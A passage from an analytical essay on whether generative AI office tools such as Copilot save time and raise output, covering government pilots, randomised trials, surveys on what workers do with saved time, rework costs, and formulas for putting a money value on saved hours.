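| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Summary of two reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |

Copilot users took four and a half minutes longer on the Excel analysis and did it worse. They made the slide nearly eight minutes faster, but it scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while slides made without Copilot scored 5. The slide would need correcting before a senior official saw it, and that might easily take longer than the eight minutes saved. The two results are not entirely separate, because the slide presented the analysis and could have repeated its errors.

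With three people in each group, one weak Excel user can produce the whole difference. The Department for Business and Trade found the non-users by asking diary keepers to name a colleague in a similar job, so the groups weren't randomly assigned. The scoring is also a little unclear. Three whole-number scores can't average 1.5, so the analyst must have given half marks or scored only two of the three outputs. The department says the results should only supplement its other findings.

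The observed-task results are easier to believe for slides than for spreadsheets, because the diaries support the slide result. People were satisfied with Copilot in 54% of the presentation tasks they recorded, compared with an average of 80% across all task types, and in 30% of presentation tasks they said that checking took longer than it would have without Copilot. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025), the department's public summary, lists scheduling and PowerPoint with image generation as uses that did not save time. For data analysis, the diaries conflict with the observed task. A diary keeper who didn't notice errors in an analysis would have had no reason to report a problem.

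### What "no robust evidence" of productivity meant

The department wrote in its evaluation that it had no "robust evidence" that the time people saved was making them more productive. It explained that this was not a key aim of the evaluation, so it had collected limited data on the question. The executive summary leaves out both the word "robust" and the explanation, which makes the finding sound much firmer than it is. The summary also says that colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement among those who had it. Those colleagues were five people in a focus group and one who replied by email.

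The evaluation could hardly have detected an improvement in productivity. The department didn't count anything its staff produced, such as briefings finished or enquiries answered. It collected no data from before the pilot, and it used its comparison group only for interviews and the observed tasks. If the licence holders had produced 5% more work that autumn, the diaries would have looked the same. The finding is therefore compatible with a rise in productivity, a fall, or no change.

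The department listed productivity as one of the three themes of its evaluation, but the questions under that heading covered only time savings and extra tasks, not what the department got done as a result.

The department could have run a better test by comparing the roughly 300 people chosen at random to receive licences with similar staff who were not chosen. It would have needed records from before and during the pilot of something measurable, such as the number of days each team takes to answer a letter. Even then, three months and 300 people spread across many teams might not have been enough to detect a gain of a few per cent.

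### Random licences and software logs

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of Copilot with a proper comparison group. The trial covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Licences were assigned at random, and for about six months Microsoft's software logged how long each worker spent on email, in meetings and in Word, so nobody had to estimate these times. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, though many of the results are not favourable to Copilot.

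The clearest effect was on email, which took the average worker 11.7 hours a week before the trial. A licence cut that by 1.3 hours, or about 15 minutes a working day, while the number of conversations people replied to stayed the same. This recorded saving on one type of task is surprisingly close to the British self-reports. Workers also gained 1.4 hours a week of what the researchers call concentration time (stretches of at least half an hour without email).

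The paper's more prominent figure is a saving of 3.6 hours a week for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The researchers calculated it by dividing the average effect of a licence by the share of workers whom the licence had turned into regular users, which their figures imply was a little over a third. They did this because regular users differ from other workers in ways that would distort a direct comparison. The calculation assumes that occasional users saved no time. If they saved some, 3.6 hours is too high. The figure comes from the May 2025 version of the paper. A catalogue entry for a version by Dillon and colleagues, which a journal has conditionally accepted, gives the email saving as two hours.

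The logs show a much smaller effect on documents. Among regular Word users, a Copilot licence made no detectable difference to the time they spent in Word, about 1.6 hours a week, or to the number of documents they finished, about three every four weeks. The average document took 187 hours from creation to completion, counting nights and weekends. People with Copilot finished about five hours sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Documents with more than one author normally took 12 days, and people with Copilot finished these 42 hours sooner, while single-author documents were no quicker. The researchers suggest that Copilot helped people keep up with their colleagues' edits.

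An earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), covered 56 firms and reported that workers with Copilot created modestly more Word documents. In the later analysis, with ten more firms, the increase in completed documents was too small to distinguish from chance.

These results don't contradict the 1.3 hours saved per drafting task in the British diaries. A document spends most of its eight days waiting for someone to return to it or comment on it, so saving an hour of writing barely changes when it is finished. But saving an hour on each document should reduce time in Word or increase the number of documents, and the logs show neither. People may have used the time to improve the text, but the researchers couldn't see the documents' content, so they can't say whether quality rose. They also left out Excel and PowerPoint, where few people used Copilot at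 the time.

### Trials that grade the work

Laboratory trials can measure quality because everyone does the same task and someone marks the results. The early trials set high expectations. *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reported that ChatGPT cut the time 453 professionals spent on short writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity* (Edelman, Ngwe and Peng) found that an AI office tool made 310 people faster at finding information, catching up on a missed meeting and drafting marketing text, even after allowing for accuracy. Participants in such trials do one task that suits the tool and don't have to wait for colleagues. Dillon and colleagues note that their estimate for documents is far smaller than Noy and Zhang's.

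A larger and more recent trial covers all three kinds of work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Some participants worked without AI, and the rest used one of 13 AI models, assigned at random. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable piece, or $30 if it received a grade of 5 or more.

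People with AI earned 81% more basic pay per minute, and their average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9. If everyone had sped up equally, a 25-minute task would have taken about 14 minutes. But a few people who rush through a task in three minutes can raise average pay per minute a lot, so the typical time saving was probably smaller.

The gains came mainly from analysis and writing. On tasks such as interpreting a statistical test or writing a report, AI raised basic pay by $0.83 a minute and the grade by 0.8 points. On tasks that also required other software, such as building slides, making a project chart or extracting data from several very long documents, the gains were $0.18 a minute and 0.3 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero. This matches the British results for slides. One reason is that Merali's participants had a chatbot that could only produce text, so they had to build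 every slide themselves.

Better models made people faster without improving their work. When Merali had the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, the best scored above 6, compared with 3.5 for people working without AI. But people working with AI scored about 4.3 whether their model was weak or strong. They improved the weak models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse. Merali concludes that people bring the work closer to their own standard. Alternatively, participants may have described the task to the model less fully than Merali did. In either case, many people missed a $15 bonus that they could have earned by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

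Graders may mark a text differently if they know that AI helped to write it, so the better trials hide this from them. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, randomly gave some participants an AI assistant and found that it narrowed the gap between people with more and less education. An AI model graded each answer ten times for content and writing. Human graders who didn't know who had used AI checked the results, and Cruces and colleagues report close agreement. The gap was still there in a follow-up exercise without the assistant, so the better work came from using the tool rather than from a lasting gain in skill.

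How people use the tool affects quality as well. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) had 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap write documents with Copilot. Half of them worked in pairs under a strict procedure, discussing a plan on a video call and then having Copilot write a draft from the transcript. They produced fewer and worse documents than pairs who worked however they liked. The procedure may not explain the whole difference, because many pairs couldn't connect to their call, and everyone who followed the procedure worked in the afternoon while the others worked in the morning. An AI model did most of the grading, and its scores were sensitive to document length. Since everybody had Copilot, the experiment can't show whether Copilot improved anything.

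### What newer models change

The British trials tested the late-2024 version of Copilot, and Dillon and colleagues tested an earlier one. Merali estimates that each year of progress in AI models cuts the time people need for a task by another 8%. At that rate, a report that took an hour with a 2024 model would take about 51 minutes with a 2026 model. The yearly cut was 10.7% for analysis and writing alone. For tasks involving other software it was 4.8%, which was not distinguishable from zero.

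These rates come from trials of chatbots, and may be too low for the agents that office workers can use now. An agent can run the analysis, create the file and correct its own formatting, the steps that held people back on slides and spreadsheets, so the old results for PowerPoint and Excel are the most likely to be out of date. METR's pilot found a speed-up of 1.8 times between two models, though on a software task.

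Some early evidence on slides comes from *AI-Generated Slides* (2026), which describes how university teachers used AI tools to turn an existing electronic textbook into lecture slides. The tools, especially those designed for programmers, saved them significant time. Students rated the AI-made slides about as highly as the others and couldn't tell which were which. The teachers present this as a first experience, not a research study. They also started with content that was already written and correct, which gave them an advantage over the civil servants and over analysts, who have to find the numbers for their slides.

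For analysis, the newer tools bring a problem that measuring time can't detect. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 designers, product managers, engineers and data scientists use an agent running a 2026 model. The participants had half an hour to build a model predicting which employees would leave, a test that a large company had used to hire data scientists. The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions said so. Without guidance, the agent calculated a stand-in for leaving from a few columns of the data, then predicted it from the same columns. The resulting accuracy of about 90% was therefore meaningless.

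Of the 20 people, 15 handed in a trained model, and 11 of those models contained this error. People who left more of the work to the agent completed more of the task but were more likely to hand in something invalid. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident and more satisfied, but their work was no better. The researchers chose the task because it provokes this mistake, and they allowed 30 minutes for a test that job applicants had several days to do. Nobody worked without AI, either, so 11 out of 20 is not an error rate for office analysis in general. The trial does show how an analyst could honestly record a large time saving in a diary for work that the company would be better off without.

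Faster analysis should also make novel tasks more common. When an agent can produce in ten minutes an analysis that would take a day by hand, people will request many analyses they would never have done themselves. The uncorrected time saving then becomes very large, the corrected one becomes a small loss, and the real benefit depends almost entirely on whether anyone needed the results.

Most randomised trials can't show what people would choose to do with AI in their own jobs, or with any time it saves them, because the researchers choose the tasks. In *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work*, a trial that Ghent University scheduled for June to September 2026, participants with and without ChatGPT all complete the same four tasks, including writing and data interpretation, and the researchers measure both time and quality. This design can show whether AI makes people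 faster or better at assigned work.

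## Where the saved time goes

Whether an employer gains from faster work depends on what people do with the time they save. In the fullest attempt to find out, a Korean survey, Suh and Oh concluded that workers mainly spend that time on leisure at work.

### How the Korean survey measured time and output

Suh and Oh work at the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, which paid for the survey. It ran online from 19 May to 17 June 2025 and covered 5,512 workers aged 15 to 64. The economists recruited them from a commercial web panel, with quotas for occupation, age and gender, and weighted the answers to match the Korean workforce. Just over half of the workers had used generative AI for their job, and 37.4% had in the previous week. The findings on time and output come from these roughly 1,800 recent users.

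Respondents first gave their total weekly hours at work, then the hours they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. Next they picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and said how AI had changed the weekly hours each task took, for example half an hour less a day. The share of time saved is this change divided by the hours actually worked. Respondents also estimated their current volume of output relative to a pre-AI level of 100, so an answer of 120 means a fifth more.

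Users saved an average of 3.8% of their working time, about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, but the savings varied widely. Around half of users saved roughly nothing, some saved more than 20%, and a few said AI had made their work take longer. About 70% of a typical user's saving came from a single task. The largest time saving on any task was 11.8%, for problem-solving and data analysis, while a handful of tasks, such as handling customer complaints, took longer with AI.

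The correlation between time saved and change in output was near zero (0.008), and Suh and Oh still found no link when they compared workers with similar jobs, ages and education. In that comparison, when workers saved an extra 1% of working time, the associated change in output was somewhere between a 0.3% fall and a 0.3% rise.

Suh and Oh calculated the 1.3-percentage-point rise in on-the-job leisure from the gap between hours at work and hours worked, so workers did not have to say directly that they had used AI to work less.

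### Why a salaried worker might keep the time

In Suh and Oh's model, workers care about pay, leisure and how fulfilling their tasks are. AI speeds up some tasks but adds work, such as writing prompts, checking answers and coordinating with colleagues. If the tool saves more time than this extra work takes, workers can produce more, rest, or spend longer on tasks they enjoy.

Whether workers use the saved time to produce more or to rest depends largely on how they are paid. A freelancer who earns $500 a report, and now finishes each in four hours instead of five, can use the time saved on four reports to write a fifth and earn another $500. A salaried analyst who owes the company four reports a week gets no immediate reward for writing a fifth, and the company may expect five from then on.

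The argument is sensible, but it leaves out bonuses, promotions and the fear of losing one's job, which all give salaried people some reason to produce more. If fixed targets explain the result, people who earn commission or charge per job should turn much more of their saved time into output than salaried people doing similar work. The overall correlation can't test that prediction.

Workers seemed to like having the extra time, but only slightly. A time saving of 3.8% was associated with a rise in job satisfaction of about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

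### What a correlation of 0.008 can show

Random error shrinks the correlation between two survey answers by an amount that depends on each answer's reliability, which is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them. The observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the true correlation were 0.6 and each answer had a reliability of 0.5, the survey would show a correlation of 0.3. If each reliability were only 0.1, it would show 0.06.

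Measurement error of this kind can hide much of a real relationship. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) compared the weekly AI use of 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, with the number of code changes they saved. In a week with twice the usual number of changes, an engineer used about 20% more AI. Correcting for the fact that the number of changes is only a rough measure of work raised the figure to about 40%.

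In the Korean survey, though, measurement error would have to be very large to hide a strong link between time saved and output. With about 1,800 users, chance can shift a correlation by roughly 0.05 in either direction, so a true correlation of 0.6 could produce the observed 0.008 only if error made up around nine-tenths of the variation in answers to each question. The answers were probably more accurate than that, because satisfaction rose with both time saved and output. Enthusiasm for AI might have inflated all three answers, but in that case time saved and output should have risen together, and they didn't.

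I find the wording of the questions more worrying than the noise.

Suppose two analysts each write four reports in 20 hours, and AI then cuts the time per report from five hours to four. Both have sped up equally, but one still writes four reports and would report four hours saved and no extra output. The other writes five reports in the same 20 hours and would report no time saved and 25% more output. In a workforce split evenly between these two types, time saved and extra output would be negatively correlated, even though half the workers had turned their whole gain into output. Including some workers with very large gains who do a little of both could easily bring the correlation close to zero.

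The answers about output are also strange. More than a third of users (36.1%) said their output had fallen, and 40.4% of those said they weren't yet used to the tools. Learning could explain some of these answers, but it is hard to see why so many people would keep using a tool that makes them produce less. Some may have taken "individual output" to mean only what they produced without AI. If AI now writes a fifth of someone's reports, that person might report a 20% fall even though the company receives as many reports as before. Where output really did fall along with hours, the shorter hours are not a time saving because the worker did less.

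The survey is decent evidence that some of the saved time becomes rest, but only weak evidence that most of it does. Taken at face value, the 1.3-percentage-point rise in the leisure share is about 31 minutes of a 40-hour week, a third of the time users reported saving. The remaining hour must have gone to other work or to shorter days, unless users overestimated what they saved.

### Rest or other tasks

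Danish workers gave a very different account. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), 85% of AI users said they moved the saved time to other job tasks, and far fewer said they took more leisure. The two results conflict less than they seem to. An analyst who finishes a report early and spends the saved time phoning customers has moved to another task but written no more reports. A question about report writing would therefore show time saved but no increase in output.

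The Danish figure also counts the people who said they spent saved time on other tasks, not the minutes they spent. Someone who spends ten saved minutes on email and fifty on a longer lunch can truthfully give that answer.

Reluctance to admit idling probably widens the gap. Asking people what they do with saved time encourages them to mention something useful, whereas the Korean economists calculated leisure from two ordinary questions about hours. Some workers do conceal things about AI from their employers. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports a survey of 6,000 people who work mainly on computers. Among those who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work, 38% played down its help to their manager and 36% hid how much it helped them. They admitted this in a survey, however, so people may be franker with researchers than with their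 boss.

Some employers want the saved time to lighten employees' workloads. *Beyond Productivity*, a report from the human resources software company Workday, includes answers from 1,700 business leaders on how they used the gains from AI. The most common answer was more strategic work (53%), but more leaders chose reducing employees' workload (45%) than increasing output without hiring (32%). What looks like shirking in a productivity figure may therefore be company policy.

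### Faster drafts, same delivery date

Time that goes back into work may not get anything to a customer much sooner. Suppose a report takes six hours to draft, waits five working days for a director's approval, and then needs two hours of changes. With eight-hour days, delivery takes 48 working hours. If AI cuts the drafting to four hours, delivery takes 46, so a one-third cut in drafting time shortens delivery by only about 4%. Even a tool that wrote the draft instantly would shorten it by only 12.5%.

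The analyst still has two free hours, but using them to write more reports can make customers wait longer. Say a team used to write five reports a week, which is as many as the director can review. With AI the team writes six, so the review queue grows by one report each week. After ten weeks, a new report has ten extra ones ahead of it and reaches the customer two weeks later than it would have before.

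Microsoft's records suggest that real documents sit idle for even more of the time. In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, regular Word users spent about two hours in the program per finished document, roughly 1% of the 187 hours the average document took to complete. This estimate is rough, since people also open Word to read other people's documents and do some of their thinking and research elsewhere.

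Dillon and colleagues found that workers changed habits they could change alone, such as how they handled email, but not those that required agreement from co-workers. Time in meetings stayed at just over five hours a week. Few co-workers had Copilot at the time, so a team could hardly reorganise its work around it. Teams with more licences didn't noticeably change their meetings either, but even in those teams only 37% of close co-workers had a licence on average.

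An employer that wants faster delivery may gain more if it helps the director review reports, or lets some go out without approval. Neither change would show up in a measurement of how quickly analysts write.

### Checking and repairing AI output

When one person saves time with AI, someone else often has to fix the result. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to whoever received the output. One objected to colleagues who send unchecked text and ask for it to be verified, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME".

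Companies with products to sell produced the best-known estimates of the time people spend reworking and supervising AI output. The coaching company BetterUp worked with Stanford University's Social Media Lab on *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*. "Workslop" is their word for AI-generated material that looks good but lacks substance. Workday hired Hanover Research to run its survey on rework. Glean, which surveyed people about supervising AI, sells AI tools that draw on a company's own data.

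| Subject | Respondents | Main figure | Gross or net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workslop | 1,150 full-time US desk workers, September 2025 | Nearly two hours to deal with each case | Gross; the net cost is about 20 minutes |
| Rework | 3,200 employees and leaders at large organisations worldwide, November 2025 | Equal to 37% of the time saved | Gross savings compared with gross repair time |
| Supervising AI | 6,000 digital workers in the US, UK and Australia, December 2025 to January 2026 | 6.4 hours a week, alongside 11 hours saved | Unclear whether the 11 hours already allow for the 6.4 |

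#### Workslop

In BetterUp's survey, 40% of workers had received workslop in the past month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that workers lost an average of one hour and 56 minutes per case, and that 53% of employees admitted sending workslop at least sometimes.

But people also send each other poor work without AI. Jacobs, in *Stop the workslop*, quotes Alex Liebscher, a research scientist at BetterUp, as saying that each case took about 20 minutes longer than if the sender hadn't used AI. By that estimate, the net time lost is about a sixth of the headline figure.

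The same correction applies to BetterUp's estimate that workslop costs $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year at a company with 10,000 staff, 40% of whom are affected. Counting only the extra 20 minutes would reduce the annual cost to roughly $1.5 million. That lower figure still depends on recipients guessing how long they would have spent on a version written without AI. The survey also does not count the benefit of AI-written material that was clearer than the sender's usual work, which recipients may not have noticed.

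#### Rework

To calculate its figure of 37%, Workday asked respondents to estimate how much time AI saved them each week, and how much time they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output that they had received from others. According to the method section of the full report, Workday added up each set of answers separately, using the midpoint of each answer band, and divided the second total by the first. A Workday blog post describes the figure as time spent "reviewing, fixing, and reworking AI outputs", which is easy to misread as people checking their own results.

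For a whole company, it is reasonable to subtract repair time from the time saved, because this counts the reader's loss against the sender's gain. But it leaves out the time people spend checking their own AI output, unless they already allowed for that when estimating their savings. It also attributes all the repair time to AI, although badly written human drafts need repair too. If a sixth of that time was extra, as in BetterUp's survey, the loss would be about 6% of the time saved. This is a rough comparison between two different surveys, but it shows how much the result depends on what readers would have done with a human draft.

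Workday says that only 14% of employees consistently achieve a net-positive outcome. This figure appears to come from grouping people by whether their savings and repair time are high or low. Someone who saves five hours and spends two on repairs might not be counted in the 14%, despite a net gain of three hours.

#### Supervising AI

In Glean's *AI has arrived at work. The organizational impact hasn't* (2026), respondents said AI saved them about 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours a week giving it context, checking its output, fixing errors and switching between tools. Glean doesn't give a net figure. The net saving is about 4.6 hours if respondents left the 6.4 hours out of their estimate, or about 11 if they had already subtracted them.

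The respondents were also unusually heavy users. Glean says the 6.4 hours made up 37% of the time people spent with AI, which implies about 17 hours a week, nearly three times the average for users in the American tracker. The category is also broad enough to include explaining a task to an AI tool, which is similar to briefing a junior colleague, and few employers would call that waste.

When people check AI output less, their own time savings look larger, but they leave the errors for somebody else. In the same survey, 69% of AI users admitted passing on AI-generated work that they hadn't verified, didn't fully understand or couldn't confidently defend.

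#### Colleagues' AI-made material at one company

The JetBrains study by Agarwal and colleagues included an anonymous survey of 412 employees, about 16% of the workforce. Of these, 299 answered a question about material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. Among those 299, 55% had handled such material, and they spent a mean of 1.6 hours a week dealing with it. The share was 73% among team leads and 50% among other staff, as one would expect if staff send drafts to their team leads for approval.

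The 1.6 hours is a gross figure, because the employees would have spent some time reading their colleagues' work anyway. The savings people reported don't account for it, since the question about time saved covered only their own use of the tool. Technical staff who used coding agents typically reported saving around ten hours a week, so even the full 1.6 hours would cancel only a modest part of their gain, though it would cancel most of the gain at an office where people save two hours a week.

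### What records of work show

With software logs, researchers don't have to ask people whether they idled, but the logs record only which program someone is using, not what the person achieves. The best evidence of this kind still comes from the Copilot trial by Dillon and colleagues. A licence cut the time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, of which 0.3 fell outside normal working time. Nearly a quarter of the saving therefore went to the workers' evenings and weekends, so it would not show up in output per paid hour.

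The rest of the time is harder to trace. Workers could have spent the longer stretches without email on careful analysis, a phone call or a walk. The only detectable increase in documents was in those written with colleagues, about one extra document per worker every 83 weeks.

A much larger set of records suggests the opposite. ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors employees' computer activity, compared 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Its *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) reports that time on email rose by 104%, time on chat and messaging rose by 145%, and time did not fall in any category of work.

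These increases are too large to be a believable effect of AI. Doubling the email time of the average worker in the Copilot trial would add nearly 12 hours to the week, but in ActivTrak's own data the average workday got nine minutes shorter between 2023 and 2025. People may start using AI when they take on a new role or a busy project, which would increase their email anyway. ActivTrak compared users with their own past, not with similar people who hadn't adopted AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the new work. The Copilot trial's random assignment makes its smaller result far more credible, though it tested an older tool.

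ActivTrak's wider sample of 163,638 employees shows little sign of a general increase in idling. Time the software classed as productive rose by 5% to six hours and 36 minutes a day, even as the workday shortened. But the company also judged nearly a quarter of employees to be at risk of disengagement, by which it means their employers aren't using their full capacity. Some employees may have more spare time even if the average employee has less.

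Watching people at work gives a better idea of why they don't rest. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* says the researchers visited two days a week from April to December 2025 and interviewed about forty people. According to Counts, writing for the university, employees worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and spread their work over more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to. The tools made them feel able to attempt more. The Korean model predicts the opposite for salaried workers, but this study covered one company in an industry excited about AI, and the researchers had no similar company without the tools for comparison.

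Engineers at JetBrains behaved similarly. In 89% of their evaluations of coding agents, technical staff said they had used the agent that week for something other than writing code, such as analysing data, researching a topic or planning. Asked what value the week's tasks had created, 59% named experiments and learning that hadn't yet produced anything tangible. The usage records fit this account, since engineers made only about 10% more code changes in weeks when they used AI twice as much as usual. Some of the remaining use was probably waste and some was useful preparation, but the records don't show how much was which.

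People may also use the time to do less of the work they dislike. MIT Sloan describes a study, co-authored by Frank Nagle, of activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers with access to generative AI did more coding and fewer other tasks. However, open-source developers have unusual freedom to choose what they work on, whereas an analyst can't stop making a weekly slide deck that their manager needs.

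## How to put a money value on a saved hour

A company pays for an AI tool in money and gets back time, so it has to convert one into the other before it can compare them. Vendors, consultants and government departments mostly use some version of the same formula:

Annual net value = users × hours saved per user × loaded hourly cost × capture rate − cost of the tool

The loaded hourly cost is the sum of pay, employer taxes, pension and overheads, divided by hours worked. The capture rate is the assumed share of saved time that goes back into useful work. A company can look up the number of users, payroll costs and the price of the tool, but it has to estimate the hours saved and usually guesses the capture rate.

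### A hundred analysts at £60 an hour

Suppose 100 analysts each work 220 days a year and cost £60 an hour. If AI saves each of them one minute a day, the team saves 367 hours a year, worth £22,000 by the formula. The table applies the two British civil service estimates, 26 and 19 minutes, to this team, assuming the 19 minutes is a daily total.

| Saving per analyst per day | Capture rate | Hours captured per year | Value at £60 an hour | Value minus licences |
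|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 minutes | 100% | 9,533 | £572,000 | £544,280 |
| 19 minutes | 100% | 6,967 | £418,000 | £390,280 |
| 19 minutes | 50% | 3,483 | £209,000 | £181,280 |
| 19 minutes | 0% | 0 | £0 | −£27,720 |

In early December 2026, Microsoft listed Copilot for large British organisations at £23.10 per user per month on an annual plan, before VAT. That is £277.20 per user a year, or £27,720 for the team. If sales, staffing and outside spending stay the same, that cost is the only figure in the example that appears in the company's accounts, whichever row of the table is right.

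According to Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organisation*, the licence now includes everyday AI, but Microsoft charges by use for work that people hand off to the software. A team that gives whole analyses to an agent will therefore pay more as it uses the agent more.

Learning to use the tool can also cost more than the licence. In a Microsoft-commissioned study of the return on Copilot, the research and consulting firm Forrester (2025) assumed that each new user spends ten hours in formal training and that every user spends another six hours a year learning informally. For the 100 analysts, that would be 1,600 hours in the first year, or £96,000 at £60 an hour. The net value at a 50% capture rate would fall from £181,280 to £85,280. The accounts would still show only the cost of the licences, because the analysts learn during hours that the company already pays for.

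Even so, the tool looks very cheap, because the licence pays for itself if each analyst puts about 76 seconds a day back into useful work. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) similarly calculated that a mid-level official would need to move about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value tasks to cover the cost of the licence. The department didn't measure how much time Copilot saved on basic administrative tasks, so the 13 minutes is a break-even target, not a measured saving. The target is so low that almost any software people find helpful would meet it, provided a saved minute is worth a minute's pay.

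The same assumption can produce very large totals. When the British government announced that its Copilot trial had saved the equivalent of a year's work by 1,130 people, the news site Verdict estimated the value at around £50 million, compared with about £5.5 million for 20,000 licences at list price. Verdict valued all the saved time at the full cost of staff, which is in effect a capture rate of 100%, but warned that none of the £50 million was a cashable saving.

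### When an hour is worth what it costs

The formula gives the right answer only if an hour's marginal product, the value of what one more hour of work would produce, equals its cost. There is good reason to expect this. If another hour of analysis brought in £80 and cost £60, the company would gain by hiring more analysts. The new analysts would take on the most valuable remaining work first, until the last hour brought in only about £60. An employer that had gone past that point would gain by cutting hours. An hour freed by AI is then like an extra hour the company gets for free, so it is worth £60.

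Transport economists have long used the same reasoning to value the time that a faster train saves a business traveller. Batley (2015), in *The Hensher equation*, lists five conditions for it to hold:

- Companies compete freely for customers and for workers.
- People can put any amount of time to productive use, however small.
- All the saved time goes into work, and none into leisure.
- Travellers do no work on the journey.
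- Employees dislike travelling exactly as much as they dislike working.

The conditions about competition, small amounts of time and leisure apply to office software too. An analyst who saves 19 minutes in six separate pieces may have no task short enough to do in three minutes. At companies with little competition, workers' marginal product can be well above their pay, so the formula gives too low a figure.

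How busy the team is matters even more. If analysts already spend Friday afternoons waiting for data, saving them another hour adds nothing until more work arrives. The same is true of a team with a fixed target, if nobody wants more than the target. A team that has done all its important analyses may use the spare time for low-value work, such as a chart its manager didn't need. That work is worth something, but less than it costs to produce.

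Pricing a saved hour at the worker's pay can also understate its value. If one director approves every report and clients are waiting, an hour of the director's time may release a report worth thousands of pounds, far more than the director's pay for that hour. A consultancy that bills £150 for an hour that costs it £60 gains £150 from another hour of work if clients are waiting, and nothing if they aren't.

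At a 50% capture rate, the 100 analysts put 3,483 saved hours a year back into work. The gain is £52,250 if an hour of that work is worth £15, and £522,500 if it is worth £150. Changing the value of an hour affects the result much more than replacing 26 minutes with 19, though public discussion is mostly about the minutes.

A capture rate can't correct this, because it measures only how much of the saved time went back into work. A company that counts any activity as useful could fill every saved minute with work nobody needs and still correctly report a capture rate of 100%. The company also needs a separate estimate of what the extra work is worth.

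#### Half credit for extra work

Transport economists have a rule of thumb, called the rule of a half, for valuing activity that people take up only because it has become cheaper. A new road shortens existing journeys and leads people to make new ones. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts*, part of the British guidance on assessing transport projects, counts the full reduction in cost for each existing trip and half of it for each new trip. Some new travellers were almost willing to pay the old cost, so they gain nearly the full reduction. Others only just decide to travel at the new cost and gain almost nothing. If new travellers are spread evenly between these extremes, their average gain is half the reduction.

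The rule applies, for example, to an analyst who makes four slide decks a month and spends five hours on each. With AI, each deck takes three hours, and the analyst makes six a month.

| Way of counting | Calculation | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| Credit every deck with the full time saving | 6 × 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Rule of a half | 4 × 2 hours, plus 2 × 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Treat the extra decks as worthless | 4 × 2 hours, minus 2 × 3 hours | 2 hours |

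A survey asking how long the month's work would have taken without AI gives the figure of 12 hours, while the correction in the Department for Business and Trade's diary study gives two. The rule of a half is a sensible compromise, but it is probably too generous for work nobody asked for, because a salaried analyst, unlike a traveller, is spending an employer's time.

### Where a capture rate of 50% comes from

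Forrester's business model for Copilot follows the standard formula closely. In the third year, 6,700 users each save nine hours a month, valued at $38 an hour. Forrester multiplies the year's total by a "productivity recapture rate" of 50%, which gives $13.7 million, then takes off 10% for risk. The only source listed for the 50% is "TEI standard", which refers to Total Economic Impact, Forrester's own method.

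Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Google Workspace With Gemini* (2026), which Google commissioned, uses the same rate. In its model, 16,000 employees save three hours a week with Google's AI assistant and put half of that time back into productive work. Senior and specialist staff save ten hours a week with a research tool and also put back half. The share may differ between the two groups, because someone who gains ten hours could take on a new project, while someone who gains three might only leave the office on time.

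In July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Forrester (2022) applied the 50% rate to the time salespeople save when they no longer have to write a business case from scratch. The rate is therefore a convention that Forrester carried over to generative AI rather than a finding about it.

Nucleus Research's *Quantifying Returns from Increased Productivity* (2007) multiplies saved time by a "correction factor" between 0 and 1 to account for the "inefficient transfer of time", meaning that workers don't spend all the time they save on more work. The firm suggests 0.7 to 0.9 for sales representatives, who earn commission, and close to 1 for supervised production-line workers. For marketing staff it suggests 0.5 or less, since they might spend the time on something other than work, such as updating their CVs. It suggests 0.5 for anyone unsure which factor to use.

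The ranking of these factors makes sense, because people with a financial reason to do more, or a manager watching, probably do put more of the saved time back into work. Nucleus Research attributes the factors to a database built from thousands of technology projects, but gives no measurements for any of the jobs. The factors also differ between versions. *Proving the Productivity Impact of KM and CRM*, a slide presentation on the same method, gives marketing managers 65%, sales representatives 70% and interns 50%. Its list ends with "France vs. Germany vs. America ???", which shows how rough the numbers are.

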